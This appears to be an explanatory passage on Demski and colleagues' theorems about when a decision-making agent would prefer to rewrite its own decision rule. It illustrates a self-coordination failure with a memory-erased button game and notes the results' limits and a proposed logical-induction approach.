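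Demski and colleagues find their first theorem unsatisfying because it applies to an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in one calculation. A bounded agent cannot do this, and an agent that did would never have to trust a later self whose choices it could not foresee. They therefore turn to a version in which the agent chooses one response at a time.

That version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows which attempt it is making. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. It may then press red twice, even though pressing green twice would have earned more, so it has a reason to rewrite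 itself.

Demski and colleagues prove that this agent, too, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, assuming that such coordination problems do not arise. In the version that best captures trust, the agent knows that its later choice will follow the same rule, but not what that choice will be. Each rewrite can change only one response and cannot force further rewrites. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew which action was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

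They describe their results as mathematical sketches. The theorems also leave ties open, because an agent that does not strictly prefer to rewrite its rule may still be indifferent between rewriting it and keeping it. For more realistic agents, they propose starting from logical induction, a theory of how an agent can assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not yet had time to work out. They have not yet proved a theorem about self-trust in that setting, and such an agent's early beliefs are a poor basis for commitments because they can be almost arbitrary.
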